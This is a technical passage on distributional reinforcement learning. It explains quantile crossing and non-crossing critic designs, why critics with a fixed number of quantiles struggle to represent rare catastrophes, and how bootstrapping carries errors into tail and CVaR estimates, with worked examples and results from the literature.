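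The same rule later puts the two estimates back in order. When the estimate for the higher level is the smaller one, it has no more targets below it than the other does, so each update shrinks the crossing by at least step/m. In a table that starts in order, a crossing is therefore never larger than one step. But with m = 200, it can take about 200 updates to disappear, and a rarely visited state gets few updates.

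A neural network has no such limit. An update for one state changes weights shared with other states, which moves their outputs by different amounts at different levels. Zhou, Wang and Feng (2020), in *Non-crossing quantile regression for deep reinforcement learning*, attribute crossings to this separate fitting of levels and to the small samples available early in training. The form of the model can also cause crossings. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, note that a model too simple for the data can have crossed quantiles even with unlimited observations. For example, two quantiles modeled as straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere.

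Crossings are common but can be very small. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained a quantile critic to schedule jobs on machines and evaluated it on more than 270,000 state-action pairs. In 74% of them, at least two adjacent outputs were out of order. The largest such crossing averaged 0.8% of the distance between the highest and lowest outputs, and its 99th percentile was 5%.

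### What a crossing does to CVaR

Take a critic with five outputs:

| Level | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4 | −9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sorted | −9 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The mean is −0.8 in either order, so an agent that maximises the average return is unaffected. Van Remmerden and colleagues checked this by sorting the outputs before each of 5,000 decisions. Only one decision changed, because of a rounding difference between two actions with nearly equal means.

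CVaR depends on the order of the outputs. Each output stands for 20% of the probability, so CVaR at 20% is the output at the lowest quantile level. This output is −4 if the agent reads the outputs by position and −9 if it sorts them first. If the true 10% quantile is −20, both estimates are far too optimistic.

Crossings affect CVaR only when they occur between outputs inside the tail and outputs outside it. In a critic with 200 outputs, CVaR at 5% is the average of the outputs for the ten lowest quantiles, so their order doesn't matter. If the tenth and eleventh outputs cross by an amount c, sorting lowers the CVaR by c/10. A crossing of 0.8% of the spread therefore changes the CVaR by 0.08% of the spread.

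### Sorting the outputs

The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs after training, which statisticians call rearrangement. Sorting takes almost no compute. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that, for any estimator and any sample size, it never increases the largest gap between the estimated and true quantiles. It also never increases the average over all levels of these gaps raised to a power p of at least 1.

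The guarantee holds for the curve as a whole, not for any individual level. The table applies it to the five outputs above under two assumptions about the true quantiles. The three upper outputs are correct under both.

| True quantiles at 10% and 30% | Error at 10%, before and after sorting | Error at 30%, before and after | Sum of squared errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and −8 | 16, 11 | 1, 4 | 257, 137 |
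| −4 and −3 | 0, 5 | 6, 1 | 36, 26 |

In the second row, the total squared error falls although the lowest quantile was exactly right before sorting and is 5 too low afterwards.

Sorting can only lower the CVaR estimate or leave it unchanged, because no ten outputs have a smaller average than the ten smallest. This helps if the critic is too optimistic, but it can also make noise look like a low tail. Suppose the return is always 10 and each of 200 outputs has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Without sorting, the outputs for the ten lowest quantile levels average 10 over repeated training runs. After sorting, the lowest ten average about 8, even though the return carries no risk. The guarantee that sorting does not increase total error still holds, because every ordering of the outputs has the same total error when the true quantiles are all equal.

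Averaging the crossed outputs instead would turn −4 and −9 into −6.5 and −6.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend sorting for steep curves, and sorting did clearly better in their simulation based on earnings data.

They also proved that sorting makes no first-order difference in large samples if the estimated curve converges to an increasing one. The proof assumes that the errors approach a regular limit at all levels together, which is generally not true for extreme quantiles. Where tail quantiles are a problem, they suggest applying the method to a narrower range of levels. They regard a persistent crossing as a sign that the model is wrong, and an agent that silently sorts its outputs loses that warning.

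### Building order into the critic

A softer approach is to add a penalty for crossings to the training loss. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) uses the sum of all crossings between adjacent outputs, multiplied by a constant. The penalty discourages crossings but doesn't rule them out, and someone has to choose the constant. Order matters more for this paper's critic than for QTD, because the critic trains each quantile on the quantile at the same level in the next state. QTD uses all the next state's outputs as a set of targets, so their order doesn't affect the update, though errors in their values do.

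Zhou, Wang and Feng made crossings impossible in a version of QR-DQN that they call NC-QR-DQN. For each action, the network produces m positive shares that add up to 1. Their running totals ψ₁ to ψₘ therefore rise from the first share to 1. Two further outputs, a scale α that cannot be negative and a shift β, turn the totals into quantiles:

qᵢ = α × ψᵢ + β

With shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, a scale of 20 and a shift of −15, the quantiles are −9, −4, 1, 3 and 5. Training iterations take 1% to 5% longer than in QR-DQN. The quantiles also no longer move independently. To lower only the first quantile from −9 to −20, the network must raise the scale above 25, lower the shift and adjust the shares.

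The non-crossing quantile network, or NQ network, uses a different set of building blocks. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, let one part of the network predict the mean of the quantiles and another the gaps between neighbours. An activation function keeps every gap above zero: it maps a raw output g to g + 1 if g is positive and to e^g otherwise. In the example, the mean is −0.8 and the gaps are 5, 5, 2 and 2. The lowest quantile is the mean minus a weighted sum of the gaps:

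−0.8 − (4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 2)/5 = −9

Here, lowering the first quantile to −20 requires changing the mean and one gap. But the lowest quantile is computed from every gap, so errors in the gaps can add up there.

Both designs need fixed levels, whereas IQN draws new ones at every update. The non-decreasing quantile function network (NDQFN), from *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), can estimate the quantile at any level. It uses fixed support levels at 0.1%, multiples of 1/32, and 99.9%. The network predicts the quantile at 0.1% and adds a non-negative increment for each further support level. Straight lines connect these quantiles, so the whole curve is non-decreasing.

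The drawback is a crude shape in the tail. The quantile curve is a single straight line between the 0.1% and 3.1% levels and flat below 0.1%. For an exponential tail, the true quantiles at the line's two ends are −6.9 and −3.5. Even if the network predicts both exactly, the line gives −5.9 at the 1% level, where the true quantile is −4.6.

Monotone splines replace the straight lines with smooth polynomial pieces. A cubic piece never decreases if the value at its right joint is at least the value at its left joint and the slope at each end is between zero and three times the slope of the straight line between them. The network then has to predict slopes as well as values. Shen and colleagues note that spline methods in statistics also impose order as a hard constraint. A smoother curve may fit better between joints, but it still depends on the values at the joints, and the outermost joint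 has the fewest observations beyond it.

### A loss that ignores the order

Crossings also disappear if the loss does not depend on the order of the outputs. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lhéritier and Bondoux, 2022) uses the squared Cramér distance, which is the area under the squared difference between two distribution functions. The method merges the m outputs with the m targets and sorts the combined list. The difference between the two functions is constant between neighbouring values, so the loss is the sum of each interval's width times the squared difference on it. Permuting the outputs leaves this sum unchanged. Sorting takes on the order of m log m operations, while the usual loss compares all m² pairs.

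Lhéritier and Bondoux proved that when the outputs are in order, the gradient of the pinball loss is m/2 times that of the new loss, the squared Cramér distance. An optimiser that ignores the overall scale of the gradient therefore follows the same path with either loss. This makes the method equivalent to sorting the outputs before applying the pinball loss.

It has two drawbacks. Every permutation of a good solution is equally good, so training may jump between them. The loss also has sharp corners, and smoothing the pinball loss with the Huber formula breaks the equivalence. In a small synthetic test, smoothing also made the learned distribution narrower than the true one.

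### Atari scores

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from game scores from 2020 to 2022, which are now mainly of historical interest. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. CR-DQN is QR-DQN with the Cramér loss.

| Method | Games | Mean | Median | Baseline | Baseline mean | Baseline median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC-QR-DQN | 57 | 1598% | 222% | QR-DQN | 864% | 193% |
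| NDQFN | 55 | 1724% | 212% | Improved IQN | 1207% | 224% |
| CR-DQN | 57 | – | 201% | QR-DQN | – | 182% |

The large gains in mean score come mostly from a minority of games. NC-QR-DQN nearly doubled QR-DQN's mean score but beat the human score in 42 games instead of 41. NDQFN had a lower median score than its baseline. It overtook the baseline, reaching 237%, only when Zhou, Zhu and colleagues added a new exploration method, which made training about 25% slower than IQN's.

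NC-QR-DQN also relied on an exploration bonus computed from the spread of the upper half of the quantiles. Crossings can distort that spread. In one scene from Montezuma's Revenge, they inflated the bonus for walking right, although jumping right was the better move. Preventing crossings plausibly makes the bonus more reliable, but this benefit concerns the upper tail.

Reviewers of the NC-QR-DQN paper, *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2020), raised several objections. One wanted comparisons with IQN and FQF, which score higher than QR-DQN and which the reviewer expected to be affected more by crossings. Another noticed that the QR-DQN baseline did much worse than in its original publication, and asked why the outputs could not simply be sorted. A third doubted that crossings would have much effect on the mean, which determines the chosen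 action.

In reply, Zhou, Wang and Feng presented a non-crossing version of IQN and promised more detailed experiments. This persuaded several reviewers, but one still questioned the baseline and noted that the new IQN scores on Breakout and Q*bert were also far below the published ones. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance without resolving the discrepancy. The published paper covers all 57 games, up from 49 in the submission, but its results table includes neither IQN nor FQF.

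Later results weaken the case that keeping quantiles in order itself raises scores. On the four games where Lhéritier and Bondoux compared the designs, the unconstrained network with the Cramér loss did better than the non-crossing networks. In 2025, Shen and colleagues compared a version of the NQ network with NC-QR-DQN on six games, and the NQ version scored higher on most of them. Both critics were ordered, so ordering can't explain the difference. Ordered critics are still being used, and *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) uses one to help balance supply and demand on a power grid.

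### From order to accuracy

Besides game scores, Shen and colleagues measured the error at each quantile level, but in ordinary regression, not reinforcement learning. They simulated data with known quantiles, trained each network 100 times and recorded the average absolute error at 19 levels, the lowest of which was 5%. One network used for comparison was an earlier ordered network, which predicts the lowest quantile and adds positive gaps to get the others. The table gives the errors at the 5% level.

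| Simulated data | Training observations | Unconstrained | NQ network | Lowest quantile plus gaps | NC-QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, heavy tails | 512 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Wave | 512 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Wave | 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Angle | 512 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The unconstrained network was more accurate than two of the three ordered ones in every row. The NQ network was the most accurate in three rows, but its advantage over the unconstrained network shrank as the sample grew. Ordering the outputs therefore does not guarantee a more accurate tail, and the choice of building blocks seems to matter more than order.

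When the wave data sample quadrupled, NC-QR-DQN's error fell by only 11%, whereas the unconstrained network's fell by 47%. Error from sampling noise would have roughly halved, so most of NC-QR-DQN's error must come from its design or training. Its results also varied widely between runs. One possible cause is a fault that Lhéritier and Bondoux found in a synthetic test, where the return was −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. In some runs, the scale α got stuck at zero and all 12 quantiles took the same value, which prevented crossing but also hid the risk in the return. A smoother activation function for α solved the problem.

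Even the best network was less accurate in the tail than in the middle. On the straight-line data, the NQ network's error was 0.30 at the 5% level and 0.09 at the median. The smaller samples had about 26 expected observations in the 5% tail, far more than a critic usually has at the 0.25% level.

The theory of the NQ network has a similar gap. Shen and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the amount by which the network's expected pinball loss, averaged over all quantile levels, exceeds that of the true quantiles. With N observations, d input features and true quantile curves of smoothness β, the bound shrinks like N^(−2β/(2β + d)), up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate in general.

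But the average error over levels can be small even when the error at the lowest levels is large. Consider a critic for the running example whose 200 outputs are all 10. It misses the catastrophe at −100, yet only its two lowest outputs are wrong. They add 0.825 and 0.275 to the expected loss, so the excess risk is 1.1/200, or 0.0055. Only a bound below 0.0055 can rule out this critic. Turning the bound into an error for each quantile requires enough probability close to that quantile, which a thin tail lacks. Their theorem for reinforcement learning allows heavy-tailed rewards, but it bounds the loss in average return, not the error of the quantiles.

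Zhou, Wang and Feng state the stronger result that repeated updates of their ordered critic converge to the exact quantiles of the return. Their condition sets each quantile equal to the reward plus the discounted quantile at the same level in the next state, which cannot hold in general when the next state is random. If one possible next state always returns −1 and another always returns 1, a single number cannot match both. Like ordinary QTD, an ordered critic can generally converge to a good approximation at best.

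Requiring quantiles to stay in order does let the estimate at one level limit the estimates at others. A middle quantile must lie between its two neighbours, but the lowest quantile is bounded only from above. If the 1% quantile is −10, the 0.1% quantile must be −10 or lower, but −11 and −10,000 both satisfy the constraint. The constraint can therefore correct a tail estimate that is too high relative to its neighbour, but it cannot determine how far down the tail extends.

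## Can a fixed number of quantiles represent a rare event?

Even with unlimited data and outputs that equal the true quantiles at their levels, a critic can fail to represent a catastrophe at all, because it stores only m numbers, each representing 1/m of the probability.

### The lowest level

The outputs of QTD and QR-DQN estimate the quantiles at the midpoint levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m), 5/(2m) and so on. If the catastrophe in the running example has probability p instead of 1%, the quantile function is −100 up to level p and 10 above it, so the number of outputs at −100 is mp rounded to the nearest whole number. If p is below 1/(2m), every output is 10. If p is between 1/(2m) and 3/(2m), one output is −100, and the critic gives the catastrophe a probability of 1/m wherever p falls in that range.

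With m = 128, the lowest level is 0.39% and each output stands for 0.78% of the probability.

| True probability p | Outputs at −100 | Probability in the critic | True CVaR at 1% | Critic's CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | −12 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.78% | −45 | −76 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.78% | −100 | −76 |

When the catastrophe has probability p = 0.2%, the critic does not represent it at all. At p = 0.5% the critic overstates the probability by 56%, and at p = 1% it understates it by 22%. Its estimate is about 0.78% in both of these cases, so an agent with this critic would be indifferent between them, although the catastrophe is twice as likely in the second.

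The error in CVaR at level α is at most the gap between the two returns times the error in the probability, divided by α. Rounding changes the probability by at most 1/(2m). With a gap of 110 and m = 128, the CVaR can therefore be wrong by up to 43 at the 1% level and 8.6 at the 5% level.

If a catastrophe's probability is below 1/(2m), its size does not affect the outputs. If 0.2% of episodes returned −100,000 and the rest returned 10, all 128 outputs would still be 10. Their mean would also be 10, although the true mean would be −190. An ordinary critic that estimates only the mean would converge to the true value.

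A fixed number of quantiles loses less of a continuous tail, but adding outputs does not always reduce the error at the tail's extreme end. In the Pareto tail with ξ = 0.5, the lowest output is −√(2m), while the average of the returns it represents is −2√m. The critic's CVaR at level 1/m is therefore 29% too close to zero, whether m is 128 or a million.

### Equal weights

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no placement of the outputs, at the true quantiles or elsewhere, solves the problem of representing the rare event. Their Proposition 1 covers every critic that describes the return by M equally weighted values, which they call particles, including critics with quantile outputs.

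The proposition assumes that p is below 1/(2M). Since each particle has weight 1/M, the critic gives the event a probability of either zero or at least 1/M, which is more than 2p, so the error is at least p in both cases. This affects an agent that takes a risky action only if the probability of catastrophe is at most some threshold δ. If no particle falls in the catastrophe, the agent accepts the risk even when δ is below p. If one particle does, the agent refuses the risk for every δ between p and 1/M, even though it should accept.

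For CVaR, let D be the gap between the ordinary return and the catastrophe. If no particle lies in the lower half of the gap, the critic's CVaR at level p is at least D/2 too high, because the true value is the catastrophe itself. If some particle does lie there, the critic's CVaR at level 1/M is at least D/2 below the ordinary return. The true CVaR at that level is only pMD below it, so the estimate is too low by at least D/2 − pMD. Every placement is therefore wrong by at least

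(D/2) × (1 − 2pM)

at one of these two levels. With p = 0.2%, M = 128 and D = 110, that is about 27.

Haußmann and Kandemir show that the placement with the smallest 2-Wasserstein distance to the true distribution moves one particle a fraction pM of the way to the catastrophe. This compromise is not very useful, because in the example it would put the particle at −18, a return that never occurs.

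The limit comes from giving every quantile equal weight. Two values with weights of 99.8% and 0.2% would describe the example exactly. C51, an older critic that learns a probability for each point on a fixed grid of returns, can represent a probability of any size. But its designer has to choose a grid that extends to the catastrophic return, and the grid's spacing limits how precisely C51 can represent that return.

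### The rare-event chain

Haußmann and Kandemir propose SV-DRL, a critic that learns the density of returns. A neural network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density, for returns with various amounts of random noise added. To draw a return, the method starts with a random value from a wide distribution and moves it along the score in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step and gradually lowering the noise level. It can draw as many returns as desired, and an event with a probability of 0.2% should appear about 200 times in 100,000 draws.

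The test is a small decision problem. A safe action returns 50 on average. A risky action usually returns 60, but with probability p it returns −80. All returns have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.64. The study used p = 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. The delay between the action and the random branch was either zero or two steps. With the two-step delay, discounting shrinks every return by about 10%.

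The return also has a second component, because most of the compared critics predict vectors of returns. Six of the seven critics use particles and differ in the loss that fits the particles to their targets. The seventh is a scalar quantile critic with 1,000 outputs, trained only on the component described above. The table gives the errors for p = 0.5% with the two-step delay and 128 particles for the particle critics. The last column is the absolute logarithm of the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities of the catastrophe. A value of 0.16 means an error of about 17%, and 8.5 means that the estimated probability was zero.

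| Critic | CVaR error at 0.1% | CVaR error at 1% | Log error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DRL sampler | 6.9 | 9.7 | 0.16 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 67 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Sliced Cramér | 70 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Energy distance | 71 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Sinkhorn | 88 | 47 | 5.6 |
| MD3QN | 100 | 41 | 7.9 |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | 120 | 56 | 8.5 |
| Scalar quantile critic | 62 | 10 | 1.8 |

Rounding accounts for most of the errors of the better particle critics. A critic with no particle in the catastrophe in 54% of its evaluations and exactly one in the rest would have average errors of about 68, 50 and 4.8, close to those of the critics in the second to fourth rows.

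Rounding can't explain the errors of the scalar quantile critic. Five of its 1,000 outputs should represent the catastrophe, yet its CVaR at 0.1%, which is its lowest output, was wrong by about half the gap. The critic matched SV-DRL only at the 1% level. The slow convergence of extreme quantiles is one possible cause, but longer training may not be enough to fix the errors. In another environment from the same study, training for ten times as many steps did not improve this critic's estimates of the rare event's probability, but tuning the learning rate did.

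Across all six combinations of probability and delay, the study made 60 comparisons on rare-event questions and 12 on ordinary ones. At 128 particles, SV-DRL had a smaller error than the best particle critic in all 72. In a repetition with new random seeds, its rare-event error was smaller by a median factor of 5. Comparing at equal particle counts favors SV-DRL, which needs more computation per particle. Against critics with 512 particles, at comparable compute, SV-DRL had the smaller error in 40 of the 60 rare-event comparisons and 10 of the 12 others. These counts do not reflect the size of the differences or whether they are statistically significant.

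With enough particles, particle critics overtook SV-DRL at estimating extreme CVaR. They needed about 10/p particles to locate a catastrophe of probability p, which places roughly ten particles inside it. At p = 0.5%, the sliced Wasserstein critic with 2,048 particles had a CVaR error of 0.30 at the 0.1% level, compared with 6.9 for SV-DRL. SV-DRL still estimated the probability of the catastrophe more accurately, with a log error of 0.16 compared with 0.26.

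The experiment is better evidence of how well a critic can store a rare event than of how well it can discover one. SV-DRL sampled the outcomes for its updates from the known transition probabilities, so an event with a probability of 0.5% appeared thousands of times in 16,000 updates. An agent that learns from its own episodes would have to experience that many catastrophes to get the same data.

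### Where the sampler fails

SV-DRL's sampler gets the probability of a catastrophe about right, but most of the remaining CVaR error comes from spreading the catastrophic returns too widely. When Haußmann and Kandemir fitted the same network directly to draws from the true distribution, without bootstrapping, the standard deviation of the rare returns was still 13 to 15 times the true value. They attribute this to the network's extrapolation where data are sparse. When p = 0.5%, CVaR at 0.1% averages the worst fifth of the catastrophes, so the extra spread lowers it.

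The sampler does much worse when returns take only a few exact values. The score then has to change very steeply between neighbouring values, which a smooth network can't fit. In a resource-gathering grid world where attacks have a 2% probability and can kill the agent, the sampler underestimated the probability of death by a factor of more than 2,000. SV-DRL also maintains 128 particles, and their estimate was off by about 16%. The running example is one of these unfavourable cases because it has only two exact returns.

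SV-DRL uses its particles instead of its sampler when the smallest gap between clusters of particles is more than six times the largest standard deviation within a cluster. It did not use this rule on the rare-event chain, where the rule would have been unsuitable. The catastrophic return there is more than 200 standard deviations from the ordinary returns, so a single particle at that return would have switched the critic back to particles, with their rounding error.

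Particles can still estimate a rare event's probability accurately on average over time. When the attack probability in the grid world is 0.5%, the true probability of death is also 0.5%, which no set of 128 particles can represent. SV-DRL's particles included a death in some updates but not others, and their average estimate over training was 0.53%. An agent that acts on the current particles doesn't benefit from this average unless it keeps a record of it.

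The theory gives no usable guarantee at this scale. The bound on the sampler's error does not depend on M, but it can exceed p. In tests on simpler problems, the bound was 4.4 to 34 times the measured error. For simulated robots, the method uses 64 particles, and Haußmann and Kandemir make no claim about the sampler in that setting.

### Does IQN escape the limit?

IQN takes the quantile level as an input, so it has no lowest level. Dabney and colleagues argued that its accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training instead of a fixed number of outputs. However, training rarely samples the extreme levels.

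With 64 uniformly drawn training levels per transition, the chance that at least one is below 0.1% is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. With 8 levels, which Dabney and colleagues found sufficient for most of the long-term gain in Atari scores, it is 0.8%. A batch of 32 transitions with 64 levels each usually includes a level below 0.1%, but for only one or two of its states. For most states, the network has to generalize to the extreme quantiles from higher levels and other states.

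IQN's encoding of the level makes this inference smoother than it should be. IQN converts a level τ into 64 numbers, cos(0), cos(πτ), cos(2πτ), ..., cos(63πτ). For every level between 0 and 0.1%, all 64 numbers lie between 0.98 and 1, so the network receives almost the same input at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It could amplify the small differences with large weights, but without strong evidence from training, its output will be nearly flat over this range. A sudden drop to a catastrophic return at the 0.05% level would be hard for it to represent.

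Estimating CVaR from sampled quantile levels adds further noise. Dabney and colleagues sampled 32 levels per decision in all their experiments. For CVaR at 10%, the levels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10%, so the chance that none falls below 0.2% is 0.98³², or 52%. Even a perfect IQN would therefore miss a catastrophe with a probability of 0.2% in about half of its decisions. Using more levels, or spacing them evenly, would reduce this noise and require some computation but no new data.

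Sampling more quantile levels from the tail would also train the network more there, but it would not supply more bad returns to learn from.

### Flow and diffusion critics

A flow critic also avoids a fixed set of outputs. It starts from a random number, often between 0 and 1, and moves it to a return in several steps, using a velocity computed by a neural network. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the usual training method pairs starting numbers with target returns at random. A low starting number then need not lead to a low return, so the starting number can't serve as a quantile level. Their critic, FlowIQN, sorts the starting numbers and the target returns before pairing them.

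In a machine-replacement task where agents were trained to maximise CVaR at 10%, FlowIQN reached −18.55, almost the same as IQN and C51 at −18.50. The same flow without sorting reached −20.08 and learned the policy that maximises the average return instead. Sorting clearly matters, but a 10% tail is a mild test of whether a method can represent rare events. On a simulated robot task that tested the whole return distribution, FlowIQN's typical 2-Wasserstein error was 18.6, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 12.2 for C51.

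FlowIQN has a weakness that matters more for rare events. When transitions are random and each recorded transition shows only one next state, it learns the average of the possible next states' quantile functions. Groom and colleagues point out that this understates the spread of returns and that drawing more target samples from the same next state doesn't help. Suppose the outcome in the running example depends on the next state. With probability 99%, the next state guarantees a return of 10, and otherwise it guarantees −100. The average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 at every quantile level, so the critic's estimates would show no risk. Sampling several next states for each state and action would avoid this, but it requires a simulator or repeated visits. The problem does not arise in their offline benchmarks, which have deterministic transitions.

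*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) uses a diffusion model to learn the quantile function directly and adds an integral formula to correct discretisation errors. It reports better results than earlier distributional critics on simulated robot control, but these results don't show how accurate the extreme quantiles are. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), flow critics of the return distribution are still largely untested in online learning, where the distribution keeps changing.

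### How many levels are worth having?

Raising m lets a quantile critic represent rarer events, but leaves fewer observations for estimating each new output. Of 10,000 returns from one state and action, about 39 should fall below the lowest level when m = 128, compared with 5 when m = 1,000 and 0.5 when m = 10,000. The lowest outputs become noisier as m grows, but the CVaR at a fixed level does not, because it still averages over the same share of the returns.

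For a separated catastrophe, we can estimate where extra outputs stop helping. Rounding changes its probability by at most 1/(2m). With N returns, the observed share of catastrophes has a standard deviation of about √(p/N). The two are equal when

m = ½ √(N/p).

For p = 0.5%, this gives about 220 outputs with 1,000 returns and about 700 with 10,000. With more outputs than that, the sampling noise is larger than the rounding error, and the critic's extra detail mainly reflects random variation in its sample.

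## How does bootstrapping carry errors into the tail?

A bootstrapped critic fits its quantiles at one state to its own estimates at the next state, so an error in one state's tail enters the training targets for the states before it. Errors arise in three ways. First, the critic reduces the return distribution to m values at every state along the path, while a direct fit would do this only once. Second, its lowest quantile estimates change slowly, and those at earlier states can't settle until those at later states do. Third, a smoothed loss or a small sample of next states can distort the targets.

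### Rounding at every state

Suppose a critic keeps m = 10 outputs, so its lowest level is 5%. From state A, the agent moves to B1 with probability 60% and to B2 with probability 40%. The probability of a catastrophe, which returns −100, is 4% from B1 and 8% from B2. All other episodes return 10, and discounting is negligible. The true probability of a catastrophe from A is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 8% = 5.6%.

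| State | True probability | Critic fitted to true returns | Bootstrapped critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| A | 5.6% | 10% | 0 |

A critic fitted directly to the returns from A represents the catastrophe, because its probability of 5.6% is above the lowest quantile level, 5%. With bootstrapping, rounding removes the catastrophe at B1 and raises its probability at B2 to 10%, so the targets at A contain a catastrophe with probability 0.4 × 10% = 4%. That is below 5%, so the bootstrapped critic misses it. The true CVaR at 10% is −51.6, but the direct fit gives −100 and the bootstrapped critic gives 10. More data would change neither estimate.

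Bootstrapping can also overstate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 6% at B1 and 2% at B2, so that the true probability at A is 4.4%. A direct fit at A would leave the catastrophe out. The bootstrapped critic rounds the 6% at B1 up to 10%, passes 6% on to A, and so includes a catastrophe in its prediction there.

No update rule can correct this error from the stored quantiles alone. If B1 had no catastrophes, the outputs at B1 and B2 would be the same as in the table, but the true probability of a catastrophe at A would be 3.2% and the correct lowest output there would be 10 instead of −100. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at one state can be computed from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next state. The mean is Bellman closed, and so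 are the mean and variance together, but a finite set of quantiles is not. The paper also shows that no method can in general keep the error small at every quantile level, so its guarantee covers only the average error over levels.

Rounding causes the largest errors when a small risk recurs. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of crashing, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. Otherwise it receives no reward and stays in the same state. With γ = 0.99, the true mean return is about −50. A critic with 10 outputs converges to 0 at every quantile level, because crashes make up only 1% of its targets and the rest are its own estimates of 0. The critic's mean converges to about −40 with 100 outputs and about −47 with 200.

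Even with 200 outputs, the lowest quantile level is 0.25%. If the risk of a crash is 0.2% per step, all 200 outputs converge to 0, although every episode eventually ends in a crash, the true mean is −17 and the true CVaR at 5% is −89. A bootstrapped critic with m outputs can therefore capture the risk only if it exceeds 1/(2m) in a single step, where it can be far smaller than over an episode.

### The quantile fixed point

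The critic in the crash example converges reliably, but to the wrong values. It converges because each update brings any two critics with the same m closer together, as measured by the largest gap between their quantiles at any state and level (the Wasserstein distance of order ∞). A Bellman update adds the same rewards to both and multiplies the next state's returns by γ, so the largest gap shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the results to m quantiles cannot widen the gap, because no single quantile can differ by more than the largest gap.

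The combined update is therefore a contraction. Repeating it makes any critic converge to the quantile fixed point, the only set of quantiles that the update leaves unchanged. With γ = 0.99, the distance to this point halves every 69 updates of all states.

If a quantile level falls on a flat stretch of the distribution function, several values qualify as the quantile, and each rule for choosing among them has its own fixed point. Rowland and colleagues proved that QTD converges to the set of these fixed points. Their theorem requires rewards to have a finite mean but not a finite variance, because no single QTD update can exceed the step size.

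They also bound the distance between a fixed point and the true distribution. If all returns lie in a range of width V, one projection changes the distribution by at most V/(2m) in average gap. Each further state adds a new error of this size and discounts the old ones by γ, so the total is at most

V / (2m(1 − γ)).

For V = 110, m = 200 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 27.5. All of that error could lie in the lowest 5% of levels, making the average error there 20 times as large. The resulting bound on the error of CVaR at 5% is 550, which is five times the whole range of returns and so too large to be informative. If the environment and policy are deterministic after the first k steps, rounding adds no further error after that point, and the bound is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ. For k = 10, this reduces the 27.5 to 2.6 and the CVaR bound to 53.

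For extreme quantiles, the largest gap is more relevant than the average one. Rowland and colleagues note that it generally does not shrink as m grows. In July 2026, Cheng, Peng and Zhang proved that under stronger assumptions it does. Let ω(h) be the largest change in the true quantile function, at any state, between two levels at most h apart. Then

largest gap ≤ ω(1/(2m)) / (1 − γ).

The two results are compatible because Cheng, Peng and Zhang assume bounded rewards with a continuous density, which rules out jumps in the quantile function. In the running example, the quantile function jumps by 110, so ω stays at 110 for every m.

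Even for smooth distributions, the bound can fall slowly as quantiles are added, because the quantile function is often steepest at its ends. If the probability of a return within x of the lowest possible return grows like x⁴, the quantile function rises near the bottom like the fourth root of the quantile level. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many quantiles.

An example by Rowland and colleagues shows how an extreme output can become too high by bootstrapping from itself. An agent moves at random between two states, with a reward of 2 in one and −1 in the other, and γ = 0.9. With two outputs per state (m = 2), the upper output at the better state converges to 20, the solution of x = 2 + 0.9x. That is the return from staying in the better state forever, which has probability zero, but the critic assigns it a probability of 50%. The other outputs bootstrap from this one, so they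 are also too high.

As m grows, one output stays at 20 but affects the others less, and with m = 100 the overall fit is very close. Reversing the signs of the rewards produces the same error in the lower tail, with the lowest output at −20. In a critic with 100 outputs, that output has a weight of 1% in the mean but 20% in the CVaR at 5%.

### How slowly the tail is learned

Even a fixed point that represents the tail well is useful only if the critic reaches it. In the running example, an estimate at level 0.5% needed about 20,000 updates to fall by 100 with a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the expected change is only −0.0005 per update, so the same fall takes about 200,000 updates, of which about 2,000 include a catastrophe. Chance has little effect on this, because the total movement over that many updates has a standard deviation of only about 4.5. If the probability of a catastrophe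 were 0.6% instead of 1%, the expected change would be a fifth as large and the fall would take a million updates.

Estimates of less extreme quantiles settle much faster. In a four-state chain with normally distributed rewards, Rowland and colleagues found that estimates of five quantiles settled after about 6,000 updates with a step size of 0.01. The lowest was at the 10% level, and the returns included no catastrophic outcome separated from the rest by a gap.

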